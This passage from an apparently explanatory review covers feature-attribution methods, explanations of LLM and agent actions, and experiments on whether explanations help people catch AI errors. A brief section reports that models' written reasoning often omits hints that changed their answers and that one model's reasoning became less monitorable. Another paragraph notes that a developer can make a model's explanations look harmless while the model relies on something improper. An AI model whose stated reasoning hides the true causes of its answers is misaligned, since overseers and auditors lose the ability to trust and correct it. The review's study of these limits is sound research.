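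They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. On 111 questions not used to make that choice, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with the lasso or as the best of 5,000 random selections. This is a stricter test than fidelity, because the researchers changed the model itself and measured the result. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers. But the study covered only one model and one school subject.

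### Larger models and agents

Kang and colleagues also studied a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a commercial model. In the trolley problem, a person can pull a lever to divert a trolley that is about to kill five people. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might strain the person's muscles. They asked the model whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The right answer is clearly "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

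SHAP attributed the model's errors to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between these two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms lowered the error rate to almost zero. The model had apparently recognised the trolley problem and given the usual answer.

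This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the explanation predicted how the real model would respond to natural, complete sentences. But replacing four words is a bigger change than replacing two, so the test would be stronger if it also replaced four other words with synonyms.

Some work from 2026 applies these ideas to agents, which are models that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. People may want to know which earlier step led to an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reveals the agent's history to the model one step at a time and records how much each step raises the probability of the action. It then tests each sentence in the most influential steps by removing it and by showing it alone.

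In one case, Llama-3.1-70B, acting as a financial adviser with instructions to be extremely frugal, recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the advice to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is eight cases that the researchers constructed, all with the same model.

The method needs the acting model's probabilities. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues studied agents that ran on GPT-4.1, whose weights are secret. They therefore gave the records of the agents' work to small open models with two to three billion weights and analysed those models instead. For each action, they asked a question such as which policy allowed the agent to cancel a flight or where it got the booking number. The table shows how often each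 method ranked the right step first, and gives a range where they tried three small models.

| Method | Right step ranked first |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, with 64 runs of a small model | 37–42% |
| Removing one step at a time | 32–45% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, based on sensitivity to small changes | 38–57% |
| The same method with three small models combined, and an LLM to settle disagreements | 64.5% |
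| The best of several leading LLMs | 60.4% |

The right step was identified by an automatic annotation that people had checked, not by experiments on GPT-4.1. The scores therefore measure whether a method finds the step that should have led to the action. If an agent cancelled the flight for a bad reason, the explanation could still cite a good one. Liu and colleagues say that they trace the visible record, not the model's internal computation.

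ContextCite's low scores are also partly due to the small models. *AttriBoT* (2024), which tested ways to reduce the computation such methods need, found that the smaller the stand-in model, the less its explanations matched those of the model it replaced. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It measured how five components of an agent's instructions affect one another, which requires testing only 32 combinations, and found that the interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

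None of the models in these studies is close to the strongest ones of late 2026. The methods run on inputs of realistic length, but most of the evidence that their explanations are accurate comes from small open models.

### Asking the model for its reasons

An LLM can also explain itself, which no other network discussed so far can do. Asking takes one extra query, and the reply is easy to read. The reply can also include things that no mask can remove, such as a general rule or a fact the model learned in training. But Kang and colleagues point out that this explanation is more output from the same model, with the same limitations. The model can make up facts about how it reached its answer, just as it can about history.

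Citations illustrate the problem. Many assistants cite passages that support their statements, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these from the passages that caused the statements. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it. A model may also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that didn't affect the answer.

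Masking can test a model's explanation of its own answer. If the explanation is that the answer was based on a certain passage, the analyst can remove that passage and see whether the answer becomes less likely. A large drop in probability supports the explanation. If the probability doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because another passage may contain the same information. In the earlier example, removing one of two identical inputs did no harm for the same reason.

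Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. But it may leave out important causes. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time. Newer models are not necessarily better. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, which means that reading it had become a less reliable way to notice problems.

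Masking doesn't depend on what a model mentions, but written reasoning makes it harder to apply. If the analyst keeps the original reasoning and masks only the documents, the answer may stay likely because it follows from the reasoning, and the documents will look unimportant. The analyst can instead have the model reason again for every variant, but each run may then produce thousands of tokens. The analyst also needs even more runs because the results will vary partly by chance.

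## When does a simple explanation misdescribe the network?

Suppose a bank's network approves every applicant who has a permanent job and refuses everyone else. Of the 1,000 applicants in the bank's records, 990 have both a permanent job and a company pension, or neither. An analyst who doesn't know the network's rule builds a surrogate that approves everyone with a pension. It matches the network in 990 cases, so its fidelity is 99%, even though the network doesn't use pensions in its decisions.

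Testing the surrogate on more applicants of the same kind may not reveal the mistake. If it is tested on 50 new applicants, it has a 60% chance of matching the network on all of them. The ten mismatches in the full records are a clue, but few people would investigate a surrogate with 99% fidelity.

Changing one feature while holding the other fixed tells the two rules apart:

| Change to all 1,000 records | Network's decisions that change | Surrogate's decisions that change | Fidelity afterwards |
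|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99% |
| Switch the pension, keep the job | 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Switch the job, keep the pension | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |

The test is fair here because people can have a permanent job without a pension, or a pension without a permanent job. If the two features always went together, the changed records would describe people who couldn't exist, as some shuffled and masked records do.

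### What importance scores reveal about changes

People often read importance scores as if they came from such a test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for a large group of methods, a positive score for income does not imply that earning more would help, and a score of zero does not imply that income makes no difference.

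The methods in this group are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the case and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, in a network with no interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual case and adds up how strongly the output reacts to each feature along the way.

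The problem appears even in a network whose only feature is income. An applicant earns €40,000, and the baseline is someone who earns €20,000 and gets a credit score of 0. Because there are no other features, both methods have to attribute the whole difference between the two credit scores to income.

| How the credit score depends on income | Applicant's credit score | Importance of income | Effect of earning €1,000 more |
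|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point per €1,000 | 20 | 20 | +1 |
| Rises by 2 points per €1,000 up to €35,000, then falls by 2 | 20 | 20 | −2 |
| Rises by 2 points per €1,000 up to €30,000, then stays flat | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rises by 1 point per €1,000 up to €30,000, then falls by 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Income has the same importance in the first three networks, but a raise would help the applicant in one, harm her in another and make no difference in the third. In the fourth, income has zero importance, but a raise would still lower her score. The importance scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline, but they don't measure how her score changes near her own income.

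Bilodeau and colleagues show that such examples exist for any importance score and any behaviour near the case. Suppose someone uses only a feature's importance to judge whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let $r$ be the chance of recognising a rising network and $s$ the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the network on which the person does worst. The theorem states that

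$$r + s \le 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the type of model can combine any behaviour near the case with connected straight-line segments elsewhere. Reasonably large networks can do this, but linear models cannot, and for them the scores do predict the effect of a change.

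The theorem concerns the worst network that a model type could represent, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used importance scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether changing the feature would strongly affect the output. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction. Predictions based on Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests.

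On some of the tabular datasets, LIME did much better than guessing, and so did simple gradients, which measure how the output reacts to a tiny change in the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. That result seems less important, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and people rarely ask what one pixel does. The networks were small, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is in large ones.

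Researchers do draw the conclusions that the theorem calls into question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* paper in which Ruishan Liu and others analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who may join a trial had no effect on the patients' measured survival. The theorem may not cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few values, and a trial either applies such a rule or doesn't. But averaging can cause the same mistake. It gave "good" in "not good" a Shapley value near zero, even though the word strongly affected the score.

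The theorem doesn't rule out direct tests. The bank can find out what another €1,000 of income would do by adding it to the application and running the network again. Proving that a feature never matters within some range takes more runs, because the output could change at a value nobody tried. If the output can't change faster than the features do, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula shows that five runs give an over 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Ten features that change together require about 20,000 runs. But for most deep networks, nobody knows how fast the output can change.

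*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if several features act as a group. It proposes scoring each group instead, which requires finding the right groups.

### Explanations of different neighbourhoods

Different methods would explain the second network in the income table differently. Its gradient at €40,000 is −2 points per €1,000. Integrated Gradients gives 20 points for a difference of €20,000, an average of +1 point per €1,000. Both numbers are right, but they cover different ranges of income.

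Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) attribute much of the apparent conflict between methods to this cause in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network around one case, but differ in which variants of the case they use and in what the linear model has to match.

| Method | Variants of the case | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
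| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion (masking single features) | Some features masked | The network's outputs |
| C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous features) | Small random changes | The network's outputs |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Tiny or small random changes | How the output reacts to changes |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature's value) | All features scaled down together | How the output reacts to changes |

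Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. They prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. This bound is zero for a linear network, so the theorem rules nothing out there, but it can be large for a strongly curved one. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a stated neighbourhood.

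Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by checking whether, when the network is itself linear, the linear model used to explain it recovers the network's weights. Suppose a network adds 0.05 days to a hospital stay for each year of age. For an 80-year-old, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 0.05. The other five methods return 0.05 × 80 = 4 days if zero replaces a missing age. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous features. Their advice suits someone who wants to know the effect of another year of age, but 4 days is a correct answer to how much of the forecast comes from age.

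### How often explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, an overlapping team (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees paid little attention to the exact scores, which different methods express on different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

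The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One network used seven features of each defendant to predict the risk category assigned by the COMPAS program. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods tended to agree more on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five chosen from seven features share at least three.

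The methods disagreed more on text. For a network that sorted news by topic, the team compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both lists, which is about the match expected if two methods picked the same 11 words and put them in random order.

On photographs, how closely two methods agreed depended on the size of the features they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

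The pattern of agreement on tabular data fits Han and colleagues' account. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Gradient × Input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but it does show that a reader given one list of reasons could have been given quite a different one.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five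 had no way to settle them, and two proposed measuring fidelity or something similar.

Intuition is a particularly poor guide for judging explanations of a network that outperforms people, because a person who always prefers the familiar explanation will reject one that reveals a pattern new to experts. That person can also miss a fault in the network by rejecting a less plausible explanation that correctly identifies an irrelevant feature the network uses.

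*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the network, since two analysts could both wrongly attribute the bank's decisions to pensions.

A developer can also build a model whose explanations look harmless even though it relies on something it shouldn't, so an auditor can't clear a model based on its developer's explanations. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), even when nobody is being deceptive, a single local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing definite about its behaviour unless someone guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. Auditors need to run the model on cases they choose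 and confirm that it is the same model the bank uses on its customers.

### Testing an explanation

Users can test explanations too, but a method can pass one test and fail another. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness.

Held-out fidelity is the easiest to measure. The user fits the surrogate to some variants of the case and checks its predictions on others. Han and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, LIME's implementations don't separate the variants this way. The test detects a surrogate that matches the variants it was fitted to only by luck. It would not have detected the error about pensions, because the new applicants resemble the old ones.

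In a deletion test, the user replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest and compares the change in output with the change from replacing random features. This test would have caught the error about pensions, since removing the pension changes none of the network's decisions. But it can miss a feature when another feature supplies the same information, just as masking can miss a passage whose information also appears elsewhere in a text.

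The replacement also affects which method does best. Han and colleagues ran deletion tests on a network that predicts life expectancy in different countries. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Someone promoting a method can therefore choose a test that favours it, so users should pick the kind of change they care about before they see the results.

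Some researchers retrain the network after removing the top features, so that it isn't tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. But as with importance scores based on retraining, the new network may switch to a substitute feature, such as the pension.

A randomised-weight check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. For example, a method that traces outlines would highlight the edges of a bird whatever the weights were, and the result could look convincing because people also recognise birds by their outlines. The check exposes such methods, but passing it proves little, because an explanation can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

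Users can test explanations against a known answer by planting a feature in the training data. A hospital could add a small mark to every training X-ray that shows pneumonia, train a network on the images, and see whether the explanations highlight the mark. The hospital first has to confirm that the network uses the mark, by removing it from some images and checking that the output changes. If the network doesn't use the mark, a faithful explanation would leave it out and wrongly seem to fail. The wolf classifier that relied on snow was a test of this kind, although it was meant to show whether people noticed the fault.

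A method that misses a planted mark is clearly unreliable for similar features, but one that finds it may still miss others. A slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners is harder to highlight than a mark in the corner because it covers the whole image. The network with the planted mark is also different from the one the hospital wants to use. Nobody knows the correct explanation for the hospital's network, as Krishna and colleagues note about real applications generally.

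### What practitioners check

Few practitioners seem to test explanations in these ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Feature importance scores were the most common type, and the 24 respondents (70.6%) who used them named 16 different techniques. More than half had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

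| How they judged whether explanations were correct (several answers allowed) | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Made sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a clear quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 8.8% |

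The last two rows together account for eight people, or 23.5%. The most common method, comparison with expert knowledge, has the same weakness as intuition. It can show that an explanation is plausible, but an unfaithful explanation can be plausible too. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality.

About three quarters of the 34 respondents still said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. About 70% of the respondents worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. It is also so small that, even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share who don't check could be from about 12% to 40%.

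Published studies test faithfulness more often, but many still don't. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences, and it classified 56% as claiming to have tested faithfulness. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

### Explanations as leads

An approximate explanation can still help someone looking for faults, because it only has to suggest what to test next. For example, a curve in Tan and colleagues' surrogate for a credit-scoring network pointed to a fault, which a direct test of the network confirmed. If the curve had been wrong, the test would only have wasted some computation.

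Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque networks after the fact, and should instead work on verifying outputs and building models that people can understand directly. They still describe the existing tools as useful for debugging. They object mainly to gaining users' trust by presenting an approximation as an account of how the network decides.

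The defence holds only when an explanation looks suspicious, because the developer can then test whether the fault is real. When nothing looks suspicious, the developer has no test to run. The explanation may look clean because the network is sound, or because the method missed the feature that matters. If a hospital deploys a network because its explanation looks clean, nobody runs the check that would reveal a missed fault.

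## Do explanations help people catch the errors of a system better than they are?

Even a faithful explanation helps a reviewer only if it improves the reviewer's decisions. To measure this, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often those people follow right advice and override wrong advice. A single accuracy score can rise even if people catch no more errors. When the adviser is better than the person, anything that makes the person more likely to follow its advice raises the score.

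### Advice without reasons

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applicants' data came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an assistant that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions described how accurate it was.

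The figure for each assistant in the table is the average for recruiters who worked alone plus the assistant's estimated effect. The figures cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| Assistant | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
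| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The study is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect assistants, but the difference in their interview decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was clearer only on the score that also counted recruiters' confidence, where the p-value was 0.05 to 0.06. Ethan Mollick writes on Big Think that recruiters with high-quality AI also made worse decisions than those with no AI, but the study's figures don't show this. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters put in more effort with the weaker assistant, spending about eleven seconds longer on each application.

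Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the headline result would replicate, partly because the instructions also praised the two assistants in slightly different words. Collins concludes from the same numbers that the recruiters overrode their assistants too often. Those with the 85% assistant would have scored about 85% if they had accepted every recommendation, but their own changes lowered their score to 74%. Those with the perfect assistant departed from it in 15% of cases and were wrong every time. The recruiters made this error in addition to putting in less effort with a better assistant.

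Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't reliably correct this. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

People can also follow a system that is worse at a task than they are. Mollick describes a task with misleading data and a tricky statistical issue. Consultants got it right 84% of the time on their own, but only 60% to 70% with a language model. According to Buijsman, a short training session on using the model made this drop in accuracy larger.

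### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Half the participants also saw the words LIME scored as most important to the prediction.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with LIME highlights |
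|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The first column is evidence that people couldn't tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer about 70% of the time, whether the model was right or wrong. The column is weaker evidence for Buijsman's claim that people gained nothing from an adviser that was 86% accurate. The model had that accuracy overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Always following it would have given a score of 50%, so the participants lost little by ignoring it.

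The highlights made people more willing to accept right advice, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05). They didn't help people reject wrong advice. People rejected slightly less of it with the highlights, but the difference could be due to chance.

### When people can see the whole model

LIME only approximates a model, so poor results with LIME could come from the approximation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. All versions made the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences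 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what their model would predict, and those who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients were the worst. But on ordinary apartments, the first group followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

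To test whether people catch errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who used the model gave higher estimates than people who didn't. Users who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price less than users who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

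The researchers think the visible formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the apartment's odd combination of rooms. Later experiments fit this explanation. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, seeing the coefficients was essentially no disadvantage for participants who read a note saying the apartment was unusual.

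### Whether a person and a system do better together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

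Bansal and colleagues also noticed that in earlier research, explanations had improved accuracy only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best combination of the two. In such studies, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer, and they would do even better by always accepting it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found similar results in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

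An average effect near zero can hide real effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues list ten earlier results on explanations and reliance, of which three were positive, three were negative and four showed no effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews this literature and concludes that explanations based on feature importance rarely help people rely on AI appropriately. It also notes that many studies found explanations harmful.

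### Clinicians

Experts might use explanations better than online volunteers do. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heatmaps also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

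The clinicians also received predictions from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave the clinicians a visible clue that something was wrong. Yet the heatmaps helped little, if at all. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

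*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. With the map, they got about seven more of the 875 readings right than with the prediction alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

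To interpret a positive result, we need to know which cases people saw. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so a reviewer who accepted everything would have got a perfect score. The study can show that explanations reduce underreliance, but not whether they help anyone notice a mistake.

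The imaging review also describes an experiment comparing LIME with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different diagnosis. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is harmful when the advice is wrong.

### Language-model assistants

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap and can be more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied how people rely on these answers, using interviews and a large controlled experiment. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the study found that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model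 cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

Inconsistencies are useful because readers can notice them without knowing the right answer. But readers can't rely on them, because a model that writes more consistently produces fewer of them even if its answers are just as wrong. Sources are a more dependable aid, provided that people open them.

The review also describes a test of three interventions meant to help people rely on language models more appropriately. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

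*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), an experiment with written explanations, found a similar pattern. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy improved by a few points. The paper warns against reading this gain as better judgement, because it found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was correct.

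*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the AI's explanations more were somewhat more inclined to rely on the system, while those who used the underlying evidence were less inclined to. These are correlations, so reading evidence may make people more sceptical, or sceptics may be more likely to read it.

Buijsman reports one result that favours explanations, from a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. The explanations may have kept people involved in solving the puzzles. Unlike a diagnosis, a puzzle also contains everything a person needs to check the reasoning.

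Since explanations tend to increase reliance, a system could offer them only when more reliance would be useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, to keep the user from rejecting good advice. This could reduce underreliance, but the system would need a way to tell when low trust is a mistake, since a user may distrust an answer because it is wrong.

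### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Buijsman cites two further studies, by Vasconcelos and others (2023) and de Jong and others (2025), in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. In both, the researchers designed the explanations to make the AI's answer easier to check.

In the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, if an AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws a route, the person only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. People are more likely to check an answer when checking takes little effort, and they can spot a mistake in a drawn route even if they couldn't have found the way out themselves.

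*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations usually fail because they don't give people a way to check the system's answer. A highlighted word shows what a model relied on when it classified a hotel review as fake, but it doesn't show whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel. Similarly, many heatmaps show a doctor which part of an image the network used, but the doctor still has to decide what that part means.

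This is a reason to prefer explanations that give evidence about the answer over those that only describe the model. It also limits how widely the positive results apply, because no explanation makes a decision like the warfarin one as easy to check as the solution to a maze.

### Why the explanations fail

At least three problems could have caused the disappointing results, and they have different consequences for research. The explanations may have been unfaithful to the model, people may not have understood them, or understanding a model may not be enough to improve decisions.

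Unfaithful explanations can't be the only problem, because the apartment experiments failed even though the coefficients people saw were the model itself. But unfaithfulness may have contributed to other failures. Researchers can test this directly by replacing real explanations with false ones without telling the users. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the importance scores among the features and showed clinicians the shuffled scores alongside the recommended insulin dose. If clinicians decide equally well with real and shuffled scores, making the scores more faithful is unlikely to help them. However, the test used only ten cases, so it could detect only a large difference.

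Buijsman favours the second reason, citing studies in which people who saw explanations were no better at predicting a system's output for new cases. The *JAMA* result also fits this view, since the heatmaps contained a clue to the models' bias that the clinicians either failed to interpret or ignored. The students who looked at LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier recognised the snow, but their task was to judge the classifier as a whole, and they had studied machine learning.

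The apartment experiments are the best evidence that making a model easier to understand is not enough to help people catch its errors. Participants who saw two coefficients understood the model better by Buijsman's measure, since they could predict its output. But their decisions were no better, and they caught the large error less often.

However, predicting a model's output is a limited kind of understanding. To catch the error, participants had to know that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment, which the coefficients didn't show. A reviewer needs to know something about the task that the model has missed. Most adults have some idea of how bathrooms affect prices, but people reviewing a system that far outperforms them may know little that it has missed.

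### How far people are from the ratio they need

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems that a single accuracy score combines. People may follow a system too often or too rarely, or they may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The ratio from the earlier calculation, the share of wrong answers that people override divided by the share of right answers they override, measures how well they can tell the two apart. A ratio of 1 means that they can't.

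| Experiment | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, verdict only | 71.9% | 70.4% | 1.0 |
| Hotel reviews, LIME highlights | 69.5% | 61.1% | 1.1 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, no explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 1.3 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 1.5 |

Explanations raised the ratio slightly in both experiments, but only because people overrode less of the right advice. They didn't override more of the wrong advice.

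These ratios are far too low for people to improve on a strong adviser by overriding it. If the hotel-review model had been as accurate as usual (86%), people who were right 55.5% of the time on their own would have needed a ratio of about 5 for their overrides to help. If they had behaved as they did in the experiment, and their errors were independent of the model's, they would have scored about 65% without highlights and 68% with them, compared with 86% for the model alone. A more accurate model might not have changed their behaviour much, because they received no feedback during the main task.

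The figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cover all cases, including those where the person would have agreed with the AI. The required ratio therefore equals the AI's odds of being right, so a ratio of 1.5 is enough only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

Few experiments have tested people with a system far better than they are. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose an AI that was about as good as the participants. One exception is an earlier study of hotel reviews, cited in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), in which people alone reached at most 62% accuracy and a simple linear model reached about 87%. Those participants were not experts. The gap between experts and the best models on the GPQA science questions may be wider. If experts were right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a model 94%, the experts would need a ratio above 8.

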